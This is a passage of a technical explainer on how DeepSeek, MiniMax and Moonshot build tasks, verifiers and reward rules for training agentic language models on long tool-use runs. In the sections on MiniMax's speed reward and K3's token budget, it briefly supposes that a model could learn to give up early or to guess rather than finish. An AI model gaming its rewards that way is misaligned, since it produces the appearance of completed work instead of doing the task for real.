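Reinforcement learning probably needs some *successful* interleaved runs at the start, however rare, and frequent tool calls are no substitute. That could explain why the one-pass model collapsed even though DeepSeek needed the right behaviour only occasionally. The one-pass model called the tool often but badly, whereas DeepSeek's V3.2 sometimes produced the trajectories DeepSeek wanted. V3.2 is also more than 20 times as large, which may make it better able to learn from a weaker start.

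### Do long runs come from imitation or from reinforcement learning?

The table above suggests that which training stage adds more accuracy depends on the task, and that harder problems need more than supervised training. On HMMT, the supervised stage accounts for 24 of the 28 points gained. On BeyondAIME, which is harder, reinforcement learning accounts for 18 of the 21. These figures assume that the finished model started from the version in the row above it.

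DeepSeek has similar evidence for tools other than Python. It trained the supervised version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning only on artificial tool-use tasks, and scores on τ²-bench, MCPMark and MCP-Universe rose substantially. However, it did this with thinking switched off, so the gains can't come from better reasoning between calls.

The evidence on run length is less direct than the evidence on accuracy. DeepSeek's sample prompt allows 20 code executions, while the finished V3.2 averaged 364 steps on BrowseComp with summaries. The model can't have learned runs of that length from examples like the sample. But DeepSeek wrote different prompts for different kinds of task, so its search examples may have been longer. The harness also extended the BrowseComp runs by restarting them.

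MiniMax raises the maximum context length in stages during reinforcement learning, so that the model masters short runs before attempting long ones. This suggests that MiniMax expects the model to learn to sustain long runs mostly during reinforcement learning.

The comparison of teachers, however, shows that imitation can set how often a model calls its tools. Two copies of one model averaged 29.3 and 1.2 calls per problem before any reinforcement learning, only because they had imitated different teachers. The supervised stage can also include long runs. Motif 3's developers used training sequences of up to 256K tokens, enough for about 300 steps at the 850 tokens per step assumed earlier.

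Reinforcement learning probably made long runs productive first, and later models then learned to produce them partly by imitation. K2.5 learned from K2 Thinking, and the final V3.2 learned from specialists already trained with reinforcement learning. Comparing a model's step counts before and after its last round of reinforcement learning, in the same harness and without resets, would show what that round added. For a model like V3.2, the comparison would understate the total contribution of reinforcement learning, because the model had already learned to imitate the specialists' runs before that round.

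## Building tasks and environments to practise on

Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to attempt. Each task comes with an environment (the tools, data and files the model acts on) and a verifier, a program or model that checks whether the result is right.

Verifiers have to be fast because training uses them so often. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on about 85,000 tool-use tasks. If the model attempted each task 16 times, it would produce about 1.4 million results to check. An expert spending ten minutes on each would need more than a century of full-time work.

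The tasks also have to be hard, since the model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Easy tasks are especially poor practice for long runs, because a model that can finish in five steps never has to keep track of what it did 200 steps earlier.

Meeting both requirements is difficult because someone who writes a hard problem usually has to solve it to find out the answer. In many of the methods below, the task writer avoids this by starting with a known answer, such as a fact from an obscure web page or a programmer's repair, and writing a task that leads to it.

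### What DeepSeek's 85,000 prompts consist of

The introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* mentions more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. A table further on divides the tasks into four groups.

| Group | Tasks | Share | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real web search | Models wrote them |
| Code | 24,667 | 29% | Real software projects | GitHub |
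| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real Python notebooks | Existing problems |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthetic | Models wrote them |

Most of the 85,267 tasks are search questions. The 1,827 artificial environments serve only the 4,417 general tasks, or about 2.4 tasks per environment. The introduction alone could give the impression that all the tasks are spread over these environments, with about 47 in each.

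The introduction also describes the data as synthesised, but more than a third of the prompts came from existing sources. The figure of 1,800 environments leaves out those for the code tasks, where each software project needs its own working set-up. DeepSeek built tens of thousands of these.

### How DeepSeek builds a general task

A model working as an agent builds the general tasks with almost no human help:

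1. The agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates suitable data and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for this database, each as a function. One might list the hotels in a city.
3. It proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. If the solution fails the check, the agent rewrites either function until it passes.
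4. It makes the task harder and updates both functions, and then does this again.
5. If the tools are no longer sufficient for the harder task, it adds more.

The solution function may call the tools and compute with their results, but it may not read the database directly, because the model in training has only the tools. A solution that relied on direct access might prove that an answer exists without showing that the model could find it.

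DeepSeek doesn't say how many times the agent raises the difficulty. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) measures how repeated rewriting affects the difficulty of command-line tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the first-round tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 2.5% of those from round 15. From round 7 on, it never solved more than 15% of a round's tasks. So an agent that keeps making tasks harder will soon produce many that the model can't learn from.

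As a final filter, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on thousands of these tasks and kept only those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. If the model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, the task is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 99% for p = 5%, 63% for p = 1% and 10% for p = 0.1%.

The filter also removes some broken tasks. The agent wrote the instructions, the solution and the check, so the solution and check can rely on an assumption that the instructions never state. The agent's own solution would still pass, but a model that sees only the instructions and tools would probably fail every time, and the filter would remove the task. The filter can't catch a check that is too lenient, because wrong answers would pass it.

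DeepSeek doesn't mention removing tasks that are too easy. When Moonshot chose mathematics, science and logic problems for the original Kimi K2, it measured how often the model solved each one before reinforcement learning and kept those of moderate difficulty.

### The trip-planning example

DeepSeek prints one general task in full. A user in Hangzhou wants a plan for a three-day trip from 1 to 3 October 2025. The plan must name a city, a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction for each day, without repeating any of them, and everything must be in that day's city. The second day has extra rules that depend on the price of the hotel, in Chinese yuan:

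| Hotel, per night | Restaurants | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 800 or more | Under 350 in total, both rated at least 4.0 | Under 120 |
| 500 to 800 | At least one rated 4.0 or higher | Under 180 |
| 200 to 500 | At least one rated 3.2 or higher | No limit |

A database of ten cities, each with 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions, would allow about 40,000 trillion plans for a three-day trip that visits a different city each day. There are 720 ways to choose three cities in order, and each day has 10 × 20 × 19 × 10 = 38,000 combinations of a hotel, two different restaurants and an attraction, which gives 720 × 38,000³ plans.

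Checking one plan takes little work. The verifier looks up 15 names, confirms that none repeats and that each place is in the right city, and applies one row of the table. Suppose the second day has an 850-yuan hotel, a 100-yuan attraction, and two restaurants rated 4.2 and 3.9 that cost 330 yuan together. The plan fails because one rating is below 4.0, but it would pass with a 450-yuan hotel and everything else the same.

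The model can solve this task without searching every combination, although DeepSeek attributes the difficulty to how many there are. The days barely affect each other once the model has picked three different cities, and a cheap hotel on the second day removes most of the restrictions. The model could list the cities, list the hotels, restaurants and attractions in three of them, look up one hotel's price and submit the plan. That takes 12 calls if the first hotel it looks up is cheap enough and the restaurant lists include ratings. The nine lists don't depend on each other, so the model could request them all in one step.

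The example is still useful practice in following conditional rules and using retrieved data instead of guessing. It also shows how easily ambiguities arise, since a hotel that costs exactly 500 yuan falls under two rows of the table and the verifier has to apply one of them.

### Search questions that defeated other agents

For the search tasks, DeepSeek starts with little-known people, places or things from web pages. One agent investigates each with search tools and turns what it finds into a question and answer. DeepSeek can set how deeply and broadly this agent explores, and so has some control over how much searching a question requires.

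Several other agents then try to answer the question. They use different model versions and instructions, so they don't all make the same mistakes. Finally, a verifying agent checks all the answers by searching the web in several passes. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is correct and every other answer is wrong.

DeepSeek keeps a question only if every answering agent gets it wrong, which is a strict test of difficulty. It doesn't give the number of agents, but if there were five, a question that each had a 50% chance of getting right would be kept only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A question that each had a 10% chance of getting right would be kept 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

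A question can also seem hard because its official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the questions have wrong official answers and the agents fail on 20% of the rest. Without a check of the official answers, about a fifth of the questions kept would be faulty, because every correct response to a question with a wrong official answer would count as a failure. The verifying agent removes some of these questions, along with questions that have several right answers, where another agent's answer could be marked wrong despite being right.

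DeepSeek's search training also includes some ordinary requests that have no single right answer. Search measurably improves the responses to these requests, and a model scores each response against written criteria.

### Repairs that tests can check

For the code tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of pairs from GitHub, each containing a reported problem and a programmer's proposed fix. Each pair needs a reasonable description of the problem, a related fix and tests. An agent then installs the project's packages and gets the tests to run, which is often the hard part with old software.

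DeepSeek accepts the set-up only if the programmer's repair makes at least one failing test pass and doesn't make any passing test fail. The shop's daily report from earlier shows why both conditions are useful. The report ignored sales with the status "PAID" because the code counted only "paid". One test could add a "PAID" sale and check that the total includes it, which would fail before the repair and pass afterwards. A second test could check that unpaid sales stay out of the total, and it should pass both times. A model that deleted the status rule would pass the first test but fail the second.

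DeepSeek started with at least two million pairs and kept no more than about one in 80. The resulting tasks cover Python, Java, C++, PHP and several other languages. They are probably closer to real work than the trip planner is, because people had already reported and fixed these problems.

### Do the artificial tasks teach anything general?

DeepSeek ran two experiments on the general tasks. One tested whether they were hard enough, using 50 tasks chosen at random.

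| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 74% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 62% | 82% |

DeepSeek used V3.2-Exp to create the tasks, even though the model usually couldn't solve them. It could do this because it developed each task and its solution together, starting from an easy version. The gap between V3.2-Exp's 12% and GPT-5's 62% may partly reflect thinking, since V3.2-Exp couldn't think while using tools. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for V3.2-Exp and 13 for GPT-5.

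Difficulty varies a lot between tasks. If GPT-5 had a 62% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would solve 98% of them within four attempts, but it solved 82%. The nine tasks it never solved may be very hard or may have faulty checks.

The other experiment tested whether practice on invented tools helps with real ones. In the training run mentioned earlier, reinforcement learning on the general tasks alone, with thinking switched off, raised V3.2's scores on τ²-bench, MCPMark and MCP-Universe. DeepSeek found no such improvement in V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning with tools covered only search and code.

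So the model seems to learn something from the smallest of the four groups, with 5% of the tasks, that it doesn't learn from the search and code tasks. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because V3.2-Exp may also differ from the other model in its supervised training. A stricter test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on general tasks and the other on an equal amount of search and code.

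The experiment also provides little evidence about runs of hundreds of steps, because DeepSeek measured scores but not run length. A model could improve on all three benchmarks by choosing better tools and arguments without making its runs longer.

### MiniMax's coding and office tasks

MiniMax also builds coding tasks from GitHub, but *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes more ways of checking them. For a repair, MiniMax uses the same two kinds of test as DeepSeek. For a new feature, the tests that came with the feature must pass. For a change that made a program faster, MiniMax looks for tests that show a stable and significant difference in speed. A model also compares each task description with its tests and adds missing information, so that the solver doesn't fail because of an unstated requirement.

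MiniMax then makes several tasks out of one change. It may add more bugs or merge neighbouring changes into one larger repair. It can also ask the model to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, instead of repairing the code. Merging is the most direct way to lengthen a run, because the model has to complete several repairs.

Another set of tasks, Terminal-Gym, starts from questions and answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. An agent turns each into a command-line task with its own container and tests. MiniMax then removes hints, such as a file's location, from the instructions but keeps the same tests for every version. If the instructions no longer name the broken file, the model has to look for it, which adds steps without requiring a new solution. MiniMax prefers the versions with fewer hints and lower success rates.

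Checking takes much more work when the model has to build an application from scratch, because there are no existing tests. Another agent verifies the result. To save time, it first checks that the program builds and loads, and rejects it immediately if it doesn't. It then clicks buttons and fills in forms in a browser to see whether the main functions work, and finally judges the design. A single check can therefore take many steps.

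In office work, the checking method depends on the product. For spreadsheets, an outside program recalculates the formulas and compares the cells with the right values. For slides, the checks include a model that reviews the finished pages as images. For reports and memos, a model checks the text against a list of criteria, including critical errors and regional appropriateness.

Some of the finance tasks start from the answer. MiniMax runs real financial tools, records what they return and then writes a question that those results answer. For spreadsheets, an agent performs a series of operations on a workbook, and MiniMax uses those operations to derive the answer and then the question. Longer series should give longer tasks, though MiniMax doesn't say how long they are.

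### Kimi K2's simulated tools

*Kimi K2* describes a different approach that Moonshot used for supervised training. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models generate over 20,000 more, for areas such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave them tasks with written criteria for success.

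In Moonshot's simulated runs, a model plays the user and a simulator produces the tools' results. The simulator keeps track of what each call has changed and sometimes returns a partial failure, which the agent has to handle. Another model checks each complete run against the success criteria, and Moonshot keeps only the runs that meet them. This produced tens of thousands of examples.

Simulating tools with a language model makes them easy to add, because nobody has to write working software for them. But the model invents the results and may contradict itself, and it has more opportunities to do so in a long run. If a simulated hotel is full at step 10, for example, it should still be full at step 200 unless someone has cancelled. Real software with a database keeps track of this automatically. In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise simulators in general for this inconsistency.

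Moonshot acknowledges that simulation isn't fully faithful, so it added real sandboxes where accuracy is crucial, mainly for programming. For reinforcement learning on software tasks, it used GitHub problems with tests and could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. This work was for the original, non-thinking K2, so Moonshot could already build such environments before K2 Thinking, but it may have trained the later model differently.

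### What later studies changed

DeepSeek's general pipeline fills a database, then writes tools for it. Dong and colleagues argue this is the wrong order. Tools a model derives from an invented database may not behave like real ones. Tasks also usually stay within a single environment, while real work often involves several services.

They instead start from records of agents using tools, most of them real. Fixed rules link two tools if one call's result supplies an argument for the next, as the date tool's result would for the forecast tool in DeepSeek's weather example. Matches on common values, such as a limit of 10 results, don't count. The rules also link tools if one changes an object that the next reads or changes, or if the second succeeds after the first returns an error. A program then follows the links to form chains of calls, runs them, and has a model describe each chain as a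 task. A task is kept only if the whole chain works again from the start and passes its checks.

Training on these tasks raised GLM-5.2's average on seven benchmarks from 44.6 to 56.6. Links from recorded calls worked clearly better than links guessed by a language model. This supports using real records, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's order fails, since V3.2 improved on unfamiliar benchmarks after practising with invented tools.

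The number of environments may matter too. In *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on sets of 100 to 422 artificial environments. Its τ²-bench score was 27.3 with 100 environments and 27.6 with 200, no better than the 27.9 without this training, but rose to 32.1 with 300 and 32.4 with 422. On another tool-use benchmark, the first 100 environments brought most of the gain. The larger sets probably also contained more tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of variety.

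More environments also mean more opportunities for faults. If a tool is broken or a check is wrong, training may penalise the model for doing the right thing. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 candidate tasks for reinforcement learning. They had a model attempt each task 16 times and scored the attempts with both a program and a language model. They kept only the 1,954 tasks on which the two sets of scores agreed well enough.

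The other 61% weren't necessarily broken, since the language model may have been wrong, and correlation is undefined when all the attempts get the same score. Still, the result suggests that an automatically written check needs testing before anyone trains on it. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used three rounds of runs to find and repair faults in tools, tasks and checks. The share of tool calls that returned an error in the selected training runs fell from 1.76% to 0.96%, and a model trained on the new runs scored 5.25 points higher on a version of Tool Decathlon.

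### How many steps the tasks take

DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot describe their tasks and data without saying how many steps the tasks need. MiniMax mentions work that takes hundreds of steps, but only when describing in general what models now do. Some later studies are more specific.

| Study | Reported length |
|---|---|
| *ToolVerse* | 3.8 linked tasks per item on average, calls not given |
| *Davinci-Tool* | 6.3 calls per run on average |
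| *WEFT* | Median of 20 linked tasks, about 40 calls |

The figure in the middle row comes from *Davinci-Tool*, for which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 30,395 successful runs. Even their tasks that combine several areas, such as notes and phone reminders, averaged only seven calls. The figure of 40 calls for *WEFT* comes from a test of its tool servers, in which 1,000 tasks had 39,864 planned calls. In reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues limited runs to 100 completions.

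Longer examples are hard to collect because one mistake can spoil the whole run. A model with a 95% chance of completing each linked task completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time. Mao and colleagues therefore saved the state after each success. When Kimi K3, which produced their supervised examples, failed a task, they restored the saved state and let it retry up to three times. In the same example, this raises the chance of completing all 20 tasks to over 99.9%.

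The way a task reaches the model also affects what it practises. In some of these runs, a simulated user reveals linked tasks one at a time, while in others the model receives them all at the start and has to plan the whole job. Continuing alone is a different achievement from following 20 user instructions, even if the number of tool calls is the same. When Mao and colleagues trained on only one kind of run, giving all the tasks at the start led to a score of 27.8% on a version of Tool Decathlon, compared with 19.4% for revealing them one at a time. Training on both kinds raised the score to 32.4%.

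However, a model can take many more steps than a task requires. It could plan the trip in 12 calls, but looking up the price of every hotel in all ten cities would alone take 100. Search questions can produce even longer runs, because the model may follow many false leads before it finds the right page. In DeepSeek's training, the 50,275 search questions are therefore a more likely source of practice in long runs than the 1,827 artificial environments.

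Even so, V3.2's context window limits how long that practice could be. At the 2,350 tokens per search step assumed earlier, 128K tokens hold about 55 steps. DeepSeek describes its methods for continuing past the window as test-time methods. Unless DeepSeek also used them in training, V3.2 was probably never trained on anything close to the 364 steps it averaged on BrowseComp with summaries.

Newer models can practise on longer sequences. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training on sequences of up to a million tokens, with a substantial share of post-training at very long lengths. A million tokens would hold more than 400 such search steps, but a long sequence might instead contain a few large documents, so we can't infer the number of steps from its length. The distribution of step counts among successful training runs would be the most useful figure, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot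 could all take it from their own logs.

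## Rewards, updates and systems for training on long runs

A verifier usually scores a run once, after the last step. At the 350 tokens per step assumed earlier (300 for reasoning and 50 for the tool call), a model writes 70,000 tokens in a 200-step run, and training has to use that one score to determine which of them to make more probable. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as runs get longer because more decisions share the same score.

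### How GRPO spreads one score over a run

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, regardless of which steps mattered. In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeed, every token of a successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and every token of a failed one has −0.25. If a successful attempt followed a false lead for 40 steps, training reinforces those steps as strongly as the search that found the answer.

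Useful steps stand out only across the whole group. Suppose the eight runs are equally long, and the model does each of these things in some of them:

| What the model does | Successes that include it | Failures that include it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the original source | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | +1.25 |
| Repeats its last search | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Searches in French first | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | +0.75 |

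Opening the source helped, so training makes it more likely. Repeating a search made no difference, so the updates for and against it cancel out. Searching in French may have been useless too, but it happened to occur in both successes, so training reinforces it until results from other tasks cancel the effect. A run of hundreds of steps can include many such coincidences.

Length also affects how strongly each token counts. Leaving out one penalty, the quantity that GRPO maximises in *DeepSeek-V3.2* is the average over a group's attempts of

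(1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and rᵢₜ measures how much the probability of token t has changed since the model generated it. Dividing by |oᵢ| gives every attempt the same total weight, so training penalizes each token in a 70,000-token failure a tenth as much as each token in a 7,000-token failure. It also reinforces each token in a short success more than each token in a long one. MiniMax and Moonshot instead divide by the total number of tokens across attempts, which weights every token equally and gives long runs more influence.

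### DeepSeek's rewards and the cost of brevity

For reasoning and tool-use tasks, DeepSeek combines an outcome reward based on fixed rules, a penalty for long outputs, and a reward for keeping to one language. For more open-ended tasks, a model scores the response against criteria written for that prompt. DeepSeek mixes all these tasks in one training stage of thousands of updates, because a model trained on one kind after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

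DeepSeek gives no formula for the length penalty, so it's unclear whether it applies to a whole run or to each completion. But there is some evidence of what it costs. DeepSeek also trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale with a reduced length penalty, and it wrote more and scored higher:

| Benchmark, without tools | V3.2 score (tokens) | Speciale score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) |
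| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3 (27,000) | 84.5 (45,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1 (21,000) | 30.6 (35,000) |

DeepSeek accepted the lower scores in the main model to save money and time. The comparison with Speciale doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, because Speciale also trained only on reasoning data and had extra data and rewards for mathematical proofs. It also doesn't directly measure tool use. The penalty may make V3.2 stop searching too early, or it may mostly remove unnecessary words.

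### Four corrections for stale data

Reinforcement learning works best when a model learns from attempts generated by its current version. DeepSeek generates a large batch of attempts, divides it into smaller batches and updates the model after each one, so by the last update the model differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts. The program that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the training program, even with the same weights.

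The ratio r in the formula corrects for this. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.20 when writing it and gives it 0.30 now, r is 1.5. DeepSeek found that the ratio wasn't enough for long training and added four corrections.

**An unbiased KL estimate.** GRPO penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. The usual estimate of this divergence can produce huge updates. Suppose the reference model and the model that wrote the token both gave it a probability of 0.1, but the current model gives it 0.001. The usual estimate pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 99. To remove the bias, DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by r, the current model's probability divided by that of the model that wrote the token. Here r is 0.01, and the weight falls to about 0.05. The best penalty strength varies by subject, and in mathematics DeepSeek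 sometimes gets better results with no penalty.

**Masking of stale failures.** DeepSeek multiplies each attempt's contribution by a mask M, which is 0 if both of these conditions hold and 1 otherwise:

Aᵢ < 0 and (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ log(π_old(oᵢₜ) / π_θ(oᵢₜ)) > δ

π_old is the probability that the generating program gave the token, π_θ is the current model's probability, and δ is a threshold. In words, training ignores an attempt that scored below the group's average if the current model would be much less likely to write it. For example, if a typical token has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, the average logarithm is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.1, training would skip a failed attempt but still learn from a successful one. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and a stale failure is a mistake it has probably stopped making.

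The condition uses a per-token average, so length alone doesn't make a run fail it. But if slow runs reach the trainer after more updates, they will be staler, and training will ignore more of their failures.

**Fixed expert routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different sub-networks during training than during generation. The update would then change parameters that had no part in producing the token. DeepSeek records which sub-networks the token used during generation and uses the same ones in training. DeepSeek calls this crucial for stability and has done it since the March 2025 version of V3.

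**Fixed sampling masks.** During generation, DeepSeek excludes very improbable tokens, which raises the probabilities of the rest. If the excluded tokens had 4% of the probability, a token at 0.60 rises to 0.625 (0.60 / 0.96). A training program that ignored the exclusion would compute r as 0.96 instead of 1, although the model hadn't changed. DeepSeek saves the list of excluded tokens and excludes the same ones in training.

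These corrections let DeepSeek train for longer. Its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training, and the company names low spending on post-training as one reason open models fall behind on hard tasks. Performance improved steadily as DeepSeek extended reinforcement learning over several months, though the company doesn't publish the curve.

### MiniMax's clipped weight

As a side effect, GRPO's clipping mainly stops the model from learning rare choices that worked. It removes a token in a successful attempt from the update once that token has become more than 1 + ε times as probable. A token that rises from 1% to 3% is three times as probable, while one that starts at 90% can become at most 1.11 times as probable.

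MiniMax uses a method called CISPO, short for Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization. As *The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines it, each token contributes

min(r, 1 + ε) × A × log π_θ

to the objective, and training treats the first factor as a constant. The cap limits a token's weight without ever removing the token. At the other end there is no minimum, so a token that the model has almost stopped using gets almost no weight.

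According to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot trained the model with a third rule, which removes a token from the update if its ratio leaves a fixed range, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The table shows a token's weight under each rule, using a hypothetical limit of 20% in both directions.

| Rule | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, successful attempt | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO, failed attempt | 0 | 1 | 3 |
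| CISPO, either | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, either | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 3 in the second row is the kind of large update that can make training unstable. CISPO and Moonshot's rule both prevent such updates, but Moonshot's also discards the rare choices that CISPO keeps. Moonshot found its rule essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. MiniMax also credits its algorithm, CISPO, with stable training. This suggests that more than one rule can work, but neither company's report compares the two.

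### A reward at every step

MiniMax considers a single final score insufficient for runs of up to 192K tokens. It gives each step t its own reward:

rₜ = α × processₜ + β × speedₜ + performanceₜ

(This r is a reward, not the ratio above.) The process reward penalises malformed tool calls and mixed languages, and favours well-structured reasoning. The speed reward compares the run's duration with a reference time. The performance reward is for doing the task, and α and β set the balance. A step's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, minus a baseline:

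Aₜ = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + ... + r_T) − B

In a simplified example with no speed reward or baseline, a five-step run solves its task and earns a reward of 1 at the end, but a malformed call in step 2 incurs a penalty of 0.1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at this step | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum from here to the end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With one final score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

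The steps after a mistake are no longer penalized for it, but step 1 still is, which is reasonable if it led to the mistake.

But all five sums include the full 1 for solving the task, so if step 3 found the answer and step 4 didn't help, both get the same credit. The process rewards that MiniMax lists mostly concern the form of the output, so they help the model learn to write valid calls but not which searches are worth making.

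MiniMax also gives a version of the sum that multiplies later rewards by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, the first of 300 steps would get only about 5% of the credit for the final result, which would make good early planning hard to learn. MiniMax doesn't publish the value of γ it uses, and setting γ = 1 removes the discount.

The speed reward is meant to encourage parallel calls, but it could also train a model to give up. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, stopping immediately earns a speed reward of 0.2, and a slow run earns no speed reward. A slow attempt with a 10% chance of success then earns 0.1 on average, less than stopping immediately. MiniMax could avoid this by rewarding speed only in successful runs, but its formula doesn't include this condition.

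Distillation can provide much finer feedback. According to codepointer, the on-policy distillation at the end of K3's training gives each token its own reward, based on the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2, the reward before clipping is about +0.69 if the teacher would have given it 0.4, and about −1.39 if the teacher would have given it 0.05. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar final stage that replaces V3.2's mixed reinforcement learning. The credit problem remains in training the teachers, which learned what a good step looks like from the usual kind of rewards.

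### Training on what the model actually read

A long run may have no single text that matches what the model saw at every step. For example, if the harness deletes all the earlier web pages at step 110, training on the whole run as one text would teach the model to write step 111 as though those pages were still there.

MiniMax avoids this by treating each call to the model as a separate training sample. The sample for step 111 contains the shortened history that the model read and the completion it wrote. Anything that happens between calls, including deletion, counts as part of the environment. The advantage still depends on the result of the whole run, so the model can learn habits that help later in the run. If runs succeed more often when the model writes down a page's main finding before the page is deleted, training reinforces that habit, even though the model's input never mentions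 the deletion.

This also lets MiniMax train with harnesses whose internals it can't see. Its training system, Forge, puts a gateway between the harness and the model and records every request and completion. The harness may summarise or delete context, or hand work to other agents, without notifying Forge.

There is some direct evidence that training under context management makes runs longer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, a page about the company's 2025 research agent, reports that search results could overflow the context window within 10 iterations and that discarding unneeded documents allowed more than 50. In an early experiment, a model trained with this method used 30% more iterations and performed better. Part of the increase may come from the extra room alone, because a model that runs out of space has to stop regardless of what it has learned.

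Training on separate samples repeats a lot of computation, because each sample contains most of the one before. In the example with a 2,000-token opening and 850 tokens per step, the samples from an 80-step run contain about 2.9 million tokens, although the run itself has only about 70,000. Forge therefore merges the samples into a tree, processing the shared beginning once and branching where the texts differ. The results are mathematically the same, because a token's computation depends only on the tokens before it.

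MiniMax reports speedups of up to 40 times. The token ratio in the example is 41, so that figure is plausible for long runs that keep their history. The saving is smaller when the harness often rewrites the history, because the samples then have less in common. Kuaishou, another Chinese company, developed a similar technique for its coding model, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).

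### When attempts take from seconds to hours

Some of MiniMax's training runs finish in seconds and others take hours, so the order in which the trainer uses them matters. For example, the first run in a queue of ten might take three hours and the others a minute each.

A trainer that takes runs strictly in order has to wait three hours for the first one, while a trainer that takes whatever is ready starts with the nine short runs. Over a large queue, taking whatever is ready fills the early batches with short, easy tasks and leaves the hard ones for later. MiniMax found that the updates then oscillate.

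Forge uses a compromise called windowed first-in-first-out scheduling. The trainer can take any finished run from a window at the front of the queue, but nothing beyond it. With a window of three and a slow first run, it would take the second and third runs and then wait for the first. MiniMax sets the window to 30% of the queue's length, so in a queue of 1,000, at most 299 later runs can overtake a slow one. MiniMax says this keeps the mix of tasks nearly as even as strict order does while greatly reducing idle time, but gives no measurements of either.

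For K3, Moonshot instead pauses the remaining runs once a certain fraction has finished and resumes them in the next round, as codepointer describes. This avoids waiting for the slowest run without discarding unfinished runs, which would have biased training towards short ones. But several versions of the model may generate parts of the same run, so Moonshot limits the resulting mismatch with a penalty on each token.

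### Moonshot's budgets

K2.5 gets an outcome reward for tasks with checkable results and another reward for staying within a token budget. Moonshot noticed that models trained under a fixed budget kept their reasoning short even when they later had more tokens available and the problem needed them.

Moonshot's solution, Toggle, switches between two phases. In one phase, any correct answer earns the full reward. In the other, a correct answer that exceeds the problem's length budget earns nothing if the model already solves that problem often enough. Moonshot sets each budget from the lengths of correct attempts at the start of training.

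Suppose a problem has a budget of 10,000 tokens and an accuracy threshold of 50%. The model makes eight attempts, and one of the correct ones uses 12,000 tokens. If six of the eight are correct, that attempt earns 0 in the budget phase. If only two are correct, it earns 1 in both phases. The model therefore learns to be brief on problems it usually solves and can still think at length about the others.

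When Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, output fell by 25% to 30% on average with almost no loss of accuracy, and the model repeated its checks less often. Output also fell on science and general-knowledge tests, although the training covered only mathematics and programming. This is one of the clearer experiments on rewards that the three companies have published, and it suggests that K2 Thinking as released wrote considerably more than it needed to. Moonshot reports the reduction in tokens but not in tool calls.

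Under K3's simpler rule, a run that exceeds its token budget scores −1, according to codepointer. Training starts with the largest budget, then lowers it to produce the models for lower reasoning effort. If a wrong answer within the budget scores 0, a model near its limit scores higher by guessing than by running over.

### Training a model to divide the work

By early 2026 Moonshot saw long sequences of tool calls as a problem in themselves. *Kimi K2.5* cites K2 Thinking as an example of a system that can take hundreds of steps, but whose running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Moonshot therefore trained K2.5 to hand parts of a task to sub-agents that work in parallel.

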